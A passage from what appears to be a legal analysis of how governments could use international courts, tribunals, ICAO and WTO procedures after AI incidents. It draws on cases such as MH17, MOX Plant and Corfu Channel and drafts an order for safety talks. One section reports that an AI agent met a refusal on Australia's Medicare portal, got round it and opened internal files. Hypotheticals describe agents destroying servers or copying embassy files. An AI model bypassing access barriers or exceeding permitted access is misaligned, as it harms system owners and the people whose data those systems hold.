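According to Penny, only about a third of ICJ cases begin under the optional clause, and more begin under treaty clauses. Treaty clauses are harder for a respondent to escape, because it usually has to leave the whole treaty or observe a notice period. But a court acting under a treaty clause can decide only whether a state has broken that treaty, so the claimant needs a treaty that contains both a duty relevant to AI and a compulsory procedure.

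The treaties closest to the subject offer little basis for jurisdiction. Of the seven governments compared below, all but China have joined the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, but disputes under it go to arbitration or the ICJ only if both sides agree. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, lets one party take another to arbitration and then to the ICJ. But states may opt out of that clause when they join, and the convention does not appear to have the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

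Some older treaties bind the United States to ICJ jurisdiction over unresolved disputes, including its 1953 friendship treaty with Japan and its 1959 convention on establishment with France. Both protect the people, companies and property of one country inside the other. If an American developer's AI agent destroyed servers that a Japanese company keeps in California, after the American authorities had ignored warnings, Japan could argue that the United States had failed to protect Japanese property as the treaty requires. Japan could not make this argument about servers in Osaka, because the United States' duty covers only Japanese property on its own territory.

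A state could also conceivably bring a case under the convention on diplomatic relations, which makes an embassy's archives inviolable wherever they are. Britain, France, Japan and Australia still accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about the convention, under a protocol that the United States has left. If a British ministry's AI agent copied files from the French embassy in London, France could take Britain to the ICJ.

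Respondents usually object that the real dispute is about something else and that the claimant is relying on the treaty only because it has a clause giving the court jurisdiction. The ICJ then asks whether the alleged acts, if proved, could breach that treaty. A government that mainly wants an explanation of an AI incident should expect this objection, especially if it relies on a treaty about property or embassies.

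### The dispute and the attempt to settle it

Even a state with a suitable clause can lose by filing too early. In August 2008, during its war with Russia, Georgia sued under the international convention on racial discrimination and accused Russia of ethnic cleansing. The convention allows states to bring a dispute to the ICJ if they have not settled it by negotiation or by the convention's own procedures. In April 2011 the ICJ dismissed the case by ten votes to six. It found that a dispute about racial discrimination had arisen only on 9 August, three days before Georgia filed, and that Georgia had not genuinely tried to negotiate about it in that time. The two governments had discussed Abkhazia and South Ossetia for years, but those talks had not concerned Russia's duties under the convention.

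Every contentious case requires a dispute, whether or not the clause mentions negotiation. One state must have made a legal claim that the other opposes, and the respondent must have known about the disagreement, or been in a position to know about it, before the case began. The Marshall Islands lost its case against Britain on this point in 2016. The claimant does not have to give notice that it intends to go to court, unless the respondent has made notice a condition, as Britain and Canada now have.

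Where a clause requires negotiation, the claimant must do more than protest: it must make a genuine attempt to discuss the duty in question, and continue until the talks fail or reach deadlock. A respondent can't defeat the case by refusing to talk, because a refusal is good evidence that negotiation has failed. For an AI incident, the claimant should send a diplomatic note that identifies the event, the duty, the information it wants and a date for the reply. General talks about AI safety, like those in Geneva and Shenzhen, would do little to meet the requirement in a later case about an incident that nobody had raised there.

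### The law of the sea convention

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has about 170 parties, including China, Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Australia, but not the United States. Countries that join generally accept compulsory settlement of disputes. The parties to a dispute must first exchange views on how to settle it. Then, unless they have chosen the same court, either can start an arbitration without the other's consent. If the other refuses to appoint an arbitrator, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appoints one. China boycotted the arbitration that the Philippines began in 2013 over the South China Sea, but the arbitrators still issued their award in 2016.

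A strong AI case under this convention would involve a ship. If an autonomous cargo vessel collided with a fishing boat on the high seas and killed sailors from another country, the state where the vessel was registered would have to hold an inquiry and cooperate with any inquiry the sailors' state held. If the state of registration refused to share the navigation system's logs, the dispute would fall well within the convention. So would a dispute over a failure to warn neighbouring states that a damaged vessel was about to pollute their waters.

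States can exclude certain subjects from jurisdiction, and many have. China, Britain, France and Canada exclude disputes about military activities, which would rule out most cases about naval drones. Australia excludes only disputes about sea boundaries and historic bays, and Japan has excluded nothing. Tribunals also look for the real issue behind a claim. In 2015 one declined to decide which state was entitled to act as the coastal state around the Chagos Archipelago, because Mauritius and Britain were really disputing sovereignty. Similarly, an intrusion into a hospital's database would not become a maritime dispute just because the data had crossed an undersea cable.

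### The civil aviation council

Aviation is the only field considered here in which the United States, China and all the others have accepted the same procedure without reservations. Article 84 of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation lets a party bring a disagreement about the convention to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) if negotiation fails. The Council consists of government representatives, so a claimant has to persuade diplomats rather than judges. Either side can appeal to the ICJ.

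For most of its history, the Council avoided ruling on the merits of disputes between member states. ICAO describes the Council's decision on Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 as its first such ruling. A missile brought down the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands held talks with Russia until it withdrew in 2020, and they brought a case against Russia before the Council in March 2022. Russia stopped taking part in June 2024, but the Council continued. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports that the Council found Russia responsible on 12 May 2025, about 38 months after the case began. The Council held that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

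According to the Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*, the two governments asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them about reparation. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) dates the Council's decision to 30 June and reports that Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Under the Chicago Convention, such an appeal suspends the decision until the Court has ruled. Australia has thus shown that a government can use a compulsory procedure to obtain a finding against a permanent member of the Security Council, but the finding took more than three years and was then appealed.

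Few AI disputes would fall under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, but some of them would be serious. When a foreign aircraft crashes and the crash causes deaths or points to a serious technical defect, the state where it happened must hold an inquiry and send its report to the state of registration. If an AI tool for air traffic control had contributed to the crash and the government withheld its findings, the victims' government would have a claim to them if the aircraft was on its register. The respondent might object that the real dispute was not about aviation. In 2020 the ICJ rejected that objection from four Arab states that had closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. It held that the ICAO Council could consider wider issues as far as it needed to in order to decide the aviation dispute.

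### World Trade Organization panels

All seven governments also belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). If consultations do not settle a complaint within 60 days, the complaining member can ask for a panel, and the respondent can delay its creation by only one meeting. After that, only a consensus of all members, including the complainant, can prevent it.

A WTO panel examines government measures that affect trade. It could hear a complaint about a ban on foreign AI services, export controls on chips or a safety test that favours domestic developers, but not one about a private company's intrusion. The WTO's agreement on services requires members to respond promptly when another member asks for specific information on their general measures. Australia could use this duty to ask how the United States regulates companies that sell AI agents abroad, but it would learn very little about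 any particular model.

The security exceptions reduce this further. Under the main agreements on goods and services, no member has to supply information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. A separate exception covers measures a member considers necessary to protect those interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. A complaint can still reach a panel, but it fails if an exception applies, because the respondent has then broken no rule.

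Governments have argued over who decides whether an exception applies. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit trade, Russia maintained that no panel could review its decision. The panel disagreed and reviewed it, but found that an emergency existed and ruled in Russia's favour. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States, which insists that each government judges its own security, appealed. The appeal left the ruling without legal force, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020. The United States has blocked appointments to it. China, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union have joined an interim arrangement for appeals among its members, but the United States has not.

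Both cases concerned trade measures. The exception for information may be wider, because it lists no circumstances against which a panel could check the government's claim. A panel might still ask whether the government was acting in good faith. A government could show this easily if it was withholding the details of how an AI system breaks into networks, but less easily if it refused to say which safety law applied. Panels can also seek information from either side, but this helps only a complainant that already has a trade case.

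### An advisory opinion

These limits on consent don't apply in the same way to advisory opinions. The UN General Assembly can put any legal question to the ICJ by majority vote, and no state has a veto. No government is a defendant, and the opinion is not binding.

The request for an advisory opinion on climate change shows how long the process can take. Students at the University of the South Pacific began the campaign in 2019, and Vanuatu announced in September 2021 that it would take it up. The United Nations' *Request by the General Assembly for an advisory opinion of the Court* (2023) dates the draft resolution to 1 March 2023 and its adoption to 29 March. After proceedings involving 99 states, the Court delivered its opinion on 23 July 2025, just under 28 months after the request and about 46 months after Vanuatu's announcement. The Court answered a request about Israel's occupation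 of Palestinian territory faster, in less than 19 months.

An opinion can also give governments a basis for further negotiation. The UN General Assembly draft resolution *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) followed up the court's climate opinion, and its sponsors included Vanuatu, Tuvalu, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea.

States that oppose a request for an advisory opinion tend to argue that it is really a lawsuit. In the proceedings on Israel, the Government of Canada (2023) urged the Court not to answer because an interested state had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction over the underlying dispute. The Court answered anyway in July 2024. The ICJ has never used its discretion to refuse a request, although its predecessor declined the Eastern Carelia request for much the same reason. The objection would be strongest against a question about a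 single incident, such as whether the United States should have warned Australia about the Medicare portal. A safer question would be what international law requires of states when AI systems developed on their territory threaten serious harm abroad, including whether they must warn others and share information.

No government appears to have publicly proposed a request to the ICJ about AI, although an obscure proposal would be easy to miss. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in March 2024, and UN News (2024) reported that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, wanted it to complement later UN initiatives. The United States would probably be less enthusiastic about such a request, because it rejects a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. A request would also be risky for the states that want such a duty, because the Court could say that existing law does not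 require governments to share safety information. Developers' home states would then cite that answer for years.

### Seven governments compared

The table shows what each government has accepted. The treaty clauses are examples, and every contentious route also requires a dispute within its subject matter.

| State | Optional clause | Treaty clauses | Law of the sea convention | Civil aviation council | WTO panels | Advisory opinion |
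|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None; notice of termination in 1985 | Treaties with Japan and France; trade agreement with Australia | Not a party | Yes | Yes, but outside the interim appeal arrangement | Cannot veto a request |
| China | None; disowned the 1946 declaration in 1972 | Usually opts out of ICJ clauses | Party; excludes boundaries and military activities | Yes | Yes | Cannot veto a request |
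| United Kingdom | 2017; excludes present and former Commonwealth members and most nuclear weapons disputes; six months' notice | Diplomatic relations protocol | Party; excludes military activities | Yes | Yes | Cannot veto a request |
| France | None; ended in 1974 | Diplomatic relations protocol; treaty with the United States | Party; excludes boundaries and military activities | Yes | Yes | Cannot veto a request |
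| Japan | 2015; excludes living marine resources; no notice required | Diplomatic relations protocol; treaty with the United States | Party; no exclusions | Yes | Yes | Cannot veto a request |
| Canada | 2023; excludes Commonwealth members, domestic matters and some fisheries enforcement; six months' notice | Human rights treaties, such as the torture convention | Party; excludes boundaries and military activities | Yes | Yes | Cannot veto a request |
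| Australia | 2002; excludes sea boundaries | Diplomatic relations protocol; trade agreement with the United States | Party; excludes boundaries | Yes | Yes | Cannot veto a request |

The British, Canadian, Japanese and Australian declarations also exclude disputes with a state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing, or accepted it only for that dispute. A government that has no declaration and expects an AI dispute with one of these four countries would have to deposit one at least a year before filing.

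### Australia against the United States

Australia does not yet seem to have a legal dispute with the United States over the Medicare portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and criticised the company's delay. But a complaint to a company does not create a dispute with its government. For a dispute to exist, Australia would have to tell the US government that it had broken a duty to warn, and the US government would have to reject the claim or leave it unanswered.

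The facts give an ally little reason to do that. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine, met a refusal and found a way round it. OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". American lawyers would quote him in any forum deciding whether the harm was serious.

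If Australia went ahead anyway, it could not rely on the optional clause, because the Government of Australia (2002) accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in relation to states that accept the same obligation, and the United States no longer does. ANZUS, their security treaty, has no clause that sends disputes to a court. Their free trade agreement, in force since 2005, provides for panels, but it covers trade and investment, and it lets each side withhold information if it determines that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests. The law of the sea convention is unavailable because the United States has not joined it, and aviation treaties don't apply because the incident involved no aircraft. A WTO panel would have no American trade measure to examine, because the incident consisted of an agent opening files on a statistics portal.

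Australia could still propose a special agreement to take the dispute to the ICJ, or file an application there and invite the United States to accept the Court's jurisdiction. The Court would send the application to the US government but take no further step unless the United States consented. France accepted such invitations from the Republic of the Congo in 2003 and from Djibouti in 2006. The United States has little reason to do the same in a case that would test its position on due diligence.

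That leaves the General Assembly, where Australia could seek support from the governments that signed the call for control of frontier models in September. If Australia announced a campaign in January 2027 and the process took as long as the climate request, the opinion would arrive in about November 2030. It might establish that states must warn one another about dangerous AI systems, which would strengthen Australia's legal position in the next incident, but it would not decide whether the United States had broken that duty in 2026.

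## What a court can order when a state refuses to talk

A government with a suitable forum can ask for an order to negotiate before the court gives its final judgment. If Australia sued Japan at the ICJ over an intrusion by a Japanese developer's AI agent, and Japan declined to discuss it, Australia might want such an order because a final judgment takes years and the danger may be immediate. International courts have made such orders. What they can order depends partly on what a legal duty to negotiate requires of a state.

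### The duty to negotiate

After Poland seized Vilnius in 1920, Lithuania kept a railway line between the two countries closed. In 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that they negotiate, and both accepted. The talks did not reopen the line, so the Council asked the ICJ's predecessor whether Lithuania had to reopen it. In October 1931 the court answered that Lithuania did not. It said the two governments had to negotiate as far as possible, with a view to an agreement, but did not have to reach one.

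An arbitral tribunal described bad faith in more detail in 1957. France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux through a hydroelectric station and return the same amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its consent. The tribunal disagreed, because this would have given Spain a veto over works on French territory, but it held that France had to consult Spain and take reasonable account of its interests. A state breaks such a duty if it ends talks without justification, delays them abnormally, disregards agreed procedures or systematically refuses to consider the other side's proposals or interests, and France had done none of these things.

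In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the ICJ told Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands to negotiate how to divide the seabed between them. It said the talks had to be meaningful, which they would not be if one side insisted on its own position without considering any change. A government must therefore be open to changing its position, but a court can't require it to make a particular concession. The three governments signed boundary treaties in January 1971.

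The failure of talks does not prove bad faith. In 2011 Greece told the ICJ that the country now called North Macedonia had negotiated in bad faith over its name. Sixteen years of talks under an interim agreement had not settled the matter, but the Court found that Greece had not proved its accusation. To prove bad faith in a case about an AI incident, Australia would need a record of its proposals and Japan's responses. Japan would have to attend the talks, consider Australia's proposals and be ready to reconsider its own position, but it could still refuse to hand over the agent's logs.

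### Orders made before judgment

Provisional measures are binding orders that a court makes to protect the rights in dispute until it can rule on them. The ICJ confirmed in 2001 that its own provisional measures are binding, after Arizona had executed a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, despite an ICJ order that the United States should do what it could to prevent the execution.

To get interim measures, the applicant has to show that the court appears to have jurisdiction, that the matter is urgent and that its rights could suffer irreparable harm without them. The ICJ also requires those rights to be plausible. Under the law of the sea convention, the risk of serious harm to the marine environment is a separate ground. Because an arbitral tribunal takes weeks or months to set up, the convention lets a state that has started an arbitration seek interim measures before the tribunal exists.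 The state first asks the other side for the measures and, if they have not agreed on a court within two weeks, can take the request to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

### Ireland, Britain and the MOX plant

In 2001, Britain was about to open a plant at Sellafield, on the English side of the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. It planned to start commissioning the plant around 20 December. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and complained that Britain had refused to share information. It began an arbitration on 25 October. On 9 November, it asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to make Britain suspend the plant's authorisation, or otherwise keep it from operating, and stop the associated movements of radioactive material through British waters.

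In *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS issued its order on 3 December, 24 days after Ireland's request, and did not stop the plant. Britain had argued that any pollution risk was "infinitesimally small". It had also assured the judges that commissioning would cause no additional sea transport of radioactive material to or from Sellafield, and that no MOX fuel would leave the plant before October 2002. The judges recorded these assurances and found that the measures Ireland wanted were not urgently needed in the short period before the arbitral tribunal could take over.

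They then used their power to order something different from what the applicant had requested. They described the duty to cooperate as a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, both under the convention and under general international law, and unanimously ordered the two governments to enter into consultations "forthwith". The consultations had three purposes:

- to exchange further information on the possible consequences of commissioning the plant for the Irish Sea;
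- to monitor the risks or effects of its operation there;
- to devise, "as appropriate", measures to prevent any resulting pollution.

Each government had to report on its compliance by 17 December, three days before commissioning was due to start. ITLOS also authorised its president to request further reports, according to its press release. The order did not specify who should attend the consultations, which documents the governments should exchange or when they should first meet. Commissioning went ahead as planned.

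The arbitral tribunal reviewed the results in June 2003. According to its order in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case* (2003), Ireland acknowledged some improvement but complained of continuing difficulties, while Britain said it had fully complied. The tribunal was satisfied that cooperation had increased since December 2001, but was concerned that it had not always been as timely or effective as it could have been. It attributed some of the problems to the lack of secure arrangements, at a suitable level of government, for coordinating the agencies involved.

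By then Ireland knew much better what to ask for. Its *Request for Further Provisional Measures* (2003) sought monthly figures for specific radioactive discharges, daily updates on the progress of nuclear shipments, full details of reportable accidents and the right to copy safety reports. Ireland was willing to keep the information confidential. The tribunal saw no need for a further order on cooperation, and pointed out that Ireland could have returned earlier if it was unhappy with how the first order was working. It instead recommended that the governments set up better arrangements and review their whole notification system, which Britain had already offered to do. It also affirmed the ITLOS measure and set dates for two more rounds of reports.

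A minister told the Irish parliament that both governments filed the first of these reports on time, on 12 September 2003 (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Plants*, 2003). After more than a year of further talks, they signed an agreement on notification and information exchange on 10 December 2004, ten days after another report to the tribunal. The wider package included visits to Sellafield by Ireland's police and its radiation protection institute, according to the minister (Oireachtas, 2005). By July 2008, Ireland had direct access to Britain's radiation monitoring system, and the institute had visited both Sellafield and the Wylfa nuclear site, according to a statement in the Oireachtas (2008).

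Ireland's legal case went much worse. The arbitral tribunal had suspended it in 2003 because the European Court of Justice might have exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute. That court ruled in May 2006 that Ireland had broken European law by taking the dispute elsewhere. The two governments had to keep reporting until February 2007, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration records, and Ireland abandoned the case that year. The Irish Examiner's *Roche admits defeat over €5m Sellafield challenge* put the cost of the case at €5 million. A separate Irish claim for confidential documents about the Sellafield plant had failed in July 2003, according to a statement in the Oireachtas (2006).

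It is hard to know how much of the later cooperation came from the order. Irish ministers had a reason to praise the results of an expensive case, and Britain had many other reasons to get on with Ireland. But the tribunal kept asking both sides to report, and in another Oireachtas (2005) record, one minister described the new access as a substantial advance on the position before the talks. About three years after ITLOS ordered consultations, Ireland obtained regular information and site visits, although it did not stop the plant.

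### Malaysia, Singapore and the joint experts

The dispute between Malaysia and Singapore began with a disagreement over whether to meet. Singapore was reclaiming land in and around the Straits of Johor, which separate the two countries. Malaysia said it had sent several diplomatic notes asking for an urgent meeting of senior officials. According to its account in ITLOS's *Land Reclamation in and around the Straits of Johor* (2003), Singapore replied that a meeting would be useful only if Malaysia could offer new facts or arguments. Singapore said it had always been willing to negotiate once Malaysia explained its concerns in detail, and that Malaysia had promised studies but not sent them.

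Malaysia began an arbitration against Singapore over land reclamation on 4 July 2003, and the two states met on 13 and 14 August. Singapore said Malaysia had broken off those talks by insisting that the reclamation stop before the talks continued. On 5 September Malaysia asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to order Singapore to suspend reclamation near the maritime boundary and in waters Malaysia claimed, provide full information, let Malaysia comment, and negotiate over the remaining issues.

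At the hearing Singapore repeated its offer to share the information, promised Malaysia a full opportunity to comment and declared itself ready to negotiate. It also undertook not to build an irreversible stone embankment around one disputed site, known as Area D, until independent experts had completed a joint study. ITLOS again declined to order a general halt. But its order of 8 October, 33 days after the request, was much more specific than the one in the MOX case. As ITLOS's *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003) sets out, the two governments had to:

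- promptly establish a group of independent experts, on agreed terms of reference, to determine the effects of the reclamation within a year and propose remedies for any harm;
- have the group prepare an interim report on Area D as soon as possible;
- regularly exchange information on the works and assess their risks or effects;
- carry out the commitments that ITLOS had noted, and consult on temporary measures for Area D.

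ITLOS also directed Singapore not to carry out the work in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. Each side had to report by 9 January 2004.

The governments appointed four experts and agreed to suspend the arbitration during the study, Singapore's foreign minister told parliament (Yeo (2005), in *Remarks in Parliament by George Yeo on Settlement Agreement*). The experts finished their unanimous report in early November 2004, after the tribunal had granted them an extra month. Singapore's agent in the case said that they had found no serious impact from the works (Koh (2005), in *Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh*). The experts still recommended changes to the design.

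The governments signed a settlement on 26 April 2005, less than nineteen months after the ITLOS order. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor* (2005) contains its terms. Singapore agreed to alter the shoreline of Area D, pay 374,400 ringgit for Malaysian fishermen and cover the cost of protecting a Malaysian jetty from erosion. The governments assigned an existing joint committee to exchange information and monitor the environment, and promised to keep each other's documents confidential. At their request, the arbitral tribunal made the settlement a binding award in September.

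The expert study gave the governments common facts to negotiate from, and they accepted its recommendations. But conditions were favourable, because Singapore had offered to take part in a study before ITLOS ordered one, and experts could measure currents and erosion. Neither case shows that an interim order would work against a government that boycotts the proceedings.

### Why the Marshall Islands and Bolivia failed

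Neither of the next two claimants obtained an order to negotiate. The Marshall Islands could cite the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court unanimously found that states must pursue in good faith, and bring to a conclusion, negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. This went further than the 1931 railway opinion, because the Court said the obligation included achieving a result.

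In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had once tested nuclear weapons, filed claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to fulfil their obligation to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six did not consent, so the claims against them went no further. In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three claims because it found that the Marshall Islands had no legal dispute with any of those countries when it filed. The Marshall Islands had made its clearest earlier statement in February 2014, at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend, where it said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The Court considered this too general because it identified no particular conduct by any of the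 three.

The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Several dissenters thought the majority was too formal, because the parties plainly disagreed by the time they argued the case. The ruling still makes it risky to rely on general appeals before suing, since a prime minister who calls on "all AI powers" to share safety information has not yet accused any of them of a breach. Britain had also argued that the Court could not judge its conduct without the other nuclear powers taking part, and the judges left that question open. A claimant that wants multilateral AI talks could face the same objection, but one that wants to discuss a single incident with the developer's home state probably would not.

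In October 2018 the ICJ ruled, by twelve votes to three, that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate with Bolivia over sovereign access to the Pacific. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and in 2013 it asked the Court to order negotiations. A 1948 treaty gave the Court jurisdiction. Bolivia relied on decades of Chilean statements, including a 1950 note in which Chile said it was open to direct negotiations on the subject. The Court found that Chile had expressed a willingness to negotiate without accepting a legal obligation to do so, and that repeating such statements did not create one.

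Diplomats preparing AI agreements often use the same kind of noncommittal language. Even if a court had jurisdiction over the United States and China, their reported agreement "in principle to explore" an incident mechanism would be weak evidence of a duty to negotiate. A clause stating that each government "shall enter into consultations within seven days of a request" would be much stronger evidence.

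### Wording an order for AI safety talks

The ICJ can make orders similar to those in the two law of the sea cases. In 2011 it allowed Costa Rica to send environmental staff into a disputed wetland, but required Costa Rica to notify Nicaragua first and do its best to find common solutions with it. In 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to report within four months on what it was doing to protect the Rohingya, and every six months after that.

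Australia would still have to meet the usual conditions in a case against Japan. It could base the request on the duty to warn of a known danger, because ITLOS applied the duty to cooperate to marine pollution and the ICJ might not extend it to software. Australia would also need evidence that the danger was continuing, for instance because the agent was still running or had left copies of itself. If the intrusion was clearly over, the Court would probably see no urgency. If Australia met these conditions, an order could read:

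1. Australia and Japan shall consult about the AI agent's entry into Australian government systems, in order to end any continuing danger and prevent a recurrence.
2. Within three days, each government shall name a delegation that includes an official with authority to make commitments and a specialist able to interpret the agent's logs. Japan shall use its available legal powers to secure the attendance of a technical representative of the developer.
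3. The delegations shall meet within seven days, and at least every two weeks after that. They shall discuss whether the agent or any copy remains active, which systems it entered, what it copied, which safeguards failed and what will prevent another intrusion.
4. Australia shall send written questions three days before each meeting. Japan shall answer them in writing by the day of the meeting. If it withholds an answer, it shall explain why and propose another way to address the concern.
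5. Within 21 days, the governments shall appoint three independent experts, who shall report within 90 days on the cause of the intrusion and on measures to prevent another. The governments and the experts shall keep the information they receive confidential.
6. Each government shall report separately to the Court within 30 days, and every 60 days after that. The reports shall list the meetings, participants, questions, answers, proposals and responses. Each government may comment on the other's report within 14 days.

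Naming the participants addresses the poor coordination in the MOX case and avoids mismatched delegations like those in Geneva in 2024. The agenda follows Ireland's 2003 list, but that list arrived eighteen months after the first order, so Australia should bring its own to the first hearing. The joint study comes from the Johor order, but the one year it allowed would be too long here because the developer could have replaced the system by then.

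The provision on the developer has no equivalent in either case. The British government owned the company that ran the MOX plant, and Singapore controlled its own reclamation, so both could easily obtain the facts. Japan might need to compel a private company, which its law might not allow. Singapore had also volunteered for a study, so if Japan objected to one, the Court might order only the talks and the reports. It would be even less likely to order Japan to hand over all the logs at this stage, particularly if Australia was also asking for them in its final claim.

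### Complying in form only

Japan could follow most of this order and still tell Australia very little. It could send a senior official with instructions to make no commitments, answer questions by repeating the developer's press release, or deliver thousands of pages of logs the night before a meeting. It could also say every two weeks that it was still reviewing the request.

One such incident proves little, since a ministry may really need time to get data from a company. The tests from Lake Lanoux concern abnormal delay and systematic refusal, so Australia would have to show a pattern. The most useful evidence would be a running list of Australia's questions, with the date and content of each reply. The Court could see from the list if Japan had given the same answer to the same question at five meetings and never offered an alternative. The Court could also ask Japan when it had requested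 the logs from the developer and when it had received them. If Japan had requested them only the day before a report to the Court was due, its claim that the review was taking time would look much weaker.

Australia could also compare what Japan said in the talks with what Japan or the developer had told others. A report to a Japanese regulator or another government might show that the information existed when Japan's delegation claimed not to have it. Participant lists and the participants' instructions, where available, would help show whether anyone present had the authority or knowledge to answer.

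Australia's own conduct would also matter. Singapore complained that Malaysia had never specified its concerns and had then refused further talks unless the work stopped. Japan could make a similar complaint if Australia demanded every log from the developer and rejected all alternatives. A narrow request for the logs from the day of the intrusion would be harder to refuse and would make any refusal easier to prove.

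If the record was poor, Australia could ask the Court to tighten the order and to find in its final judgment that Japan had breached it. It should not expect a quick finding of bad faith. In 2003 the MOX tribunal had competing accounts of whether Britain had disclosed enough information soon enough, and decided it did not need to resolve them at that stage.

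## Getting documents from a state that pleads secrecy

A list of evasive answers might help Australia prove that Japan had negotiated in bad faith, but Australia would still not have the agent's logs. It could ask a court for them as evidence that Japan knew of the intrusion and gave no warning. Or it could claim a legal right to them, so that the court's final judgment would order Japan to hand them over. If Australia did both, a court that demanded the logs as evidence and passed them on would give Australia what it had sued for before deciding whether it was entitled to them. Japan may respond to either request by saying that the logs are secret.

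### What tribunals may demand

The ICJ has weak powers to obtain evidence. Under Article 49 of its Statute, it may call on a government to produce any document and take formal note of a refusal, but it cannot impose a penalty. However, its interim orders are binding and can require a state to preserve evidence, as its 2020 order against Myanmar did for evidence relating to the alleged crimes. Australia should seek a similar order at the start of its case, because a developer may routinely delete old logs and a later ruling could not recover them.

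WTO panels may seek information from any member, and the member "should respond promptly and fully". In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), Brazil complained that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets, and the panel asked Canada how it had financed a sale to an American airline. Canada refused to answer because it considered the panel's confidentiality rules too weak. The Appellate Body held that "should" expressed a duty here, and that Canada had to answer.

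The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried people for war crimes and genocide, could order any government to produce documents. It had this power because the UN Security Council created it in 1993 under the part of the UN Charter that lets the Council bind every member, and Article 29 of the tribunal's statute required all states to comply with its orders. The United States or China could veto a similar tribunal for AI.

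### Two sets of records the ICJ never saw

When Britain sued Albania over the mines in the Corfu Channel, Albania replied that British warships had violated its sovereignty by sailing through. That claim depended on whether their passage was "innocent", meaning broadly that it did not threaten the coastal state. A British commander's report mentioned orders known as XCU, and the judges asked to see them. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) records that Britain pleaded naval secrecy and that its witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. The judges said they could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from those supported by the actual events in the channel, and they found that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

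The orders are now public, and Carty (2004), in *The Corfu Channel Case*, used British archives to reconstruct why the government withheld them. The Attorney General, Hartley Shawcross, thought they showed an intention of "trailing our coats", that is, of provoking Albania to fire. He first favoured disclosure, because a refusal might look even worse, but by late October 1948 he believed disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages. In January 1949 the Admiralty accepted that its security objections did not justify refusing to show the orders to the judges alone. Officials also considered deleting the sensitive passages. The government still withheld everything, after the Admiralty had argued that it was safer to let the judges infer British intentions from the ships' behaviour.

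Carty concludes that officials feared losing the case rather than a breach of security. He adds that the deception was probably unnecessary, because the Court held that Britain could lawfully send ships to test Albania's attitude. Albania could not check the secrecy plea, and the public waited decades for the documents. In a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1981), a member of parliament counted 101 items on the case that the government was still withholding and 12 more that it had retained indefinitely.

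In Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention, the Court did not ask Serbia for the missing records, so Serbia defied no order by withholding them from Bosnia. Bosnia had copies of minutes from the Supreme Defence Council, which Peščanik describes as in charge of the Yugoslav army and the country's overall strategic goals, but Serbia had blacked out parts of them as military secrets. Bosnia hoped the full text would show how far Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the Srebrenica massacre. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, says in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that his team asked the judges to order disclosure, and that they replied that they already had enough evidence.

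In February 2007 the Court held that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, and that it had not fully cooperated with the Yugoslavia tribunal (International Court of Justice 2007). The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the judges should have required the unedited records and, if Serbia had refused, drawn inferences more freely. Later that year the researcher Edina Bećirević wrote, in an article that Balkan Witness lists, that extracts published in Montenegro were a hint that the Court might have been wrong.

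A state that discovers a decisive new fact can ask the ICJ to revise a judgment, but only within ten years of that judgment. Softić filed such a request in February 2017, days before the deadline. The Court took no action because Bosnia's presidency had not authorised the request.

### An order that binds the state

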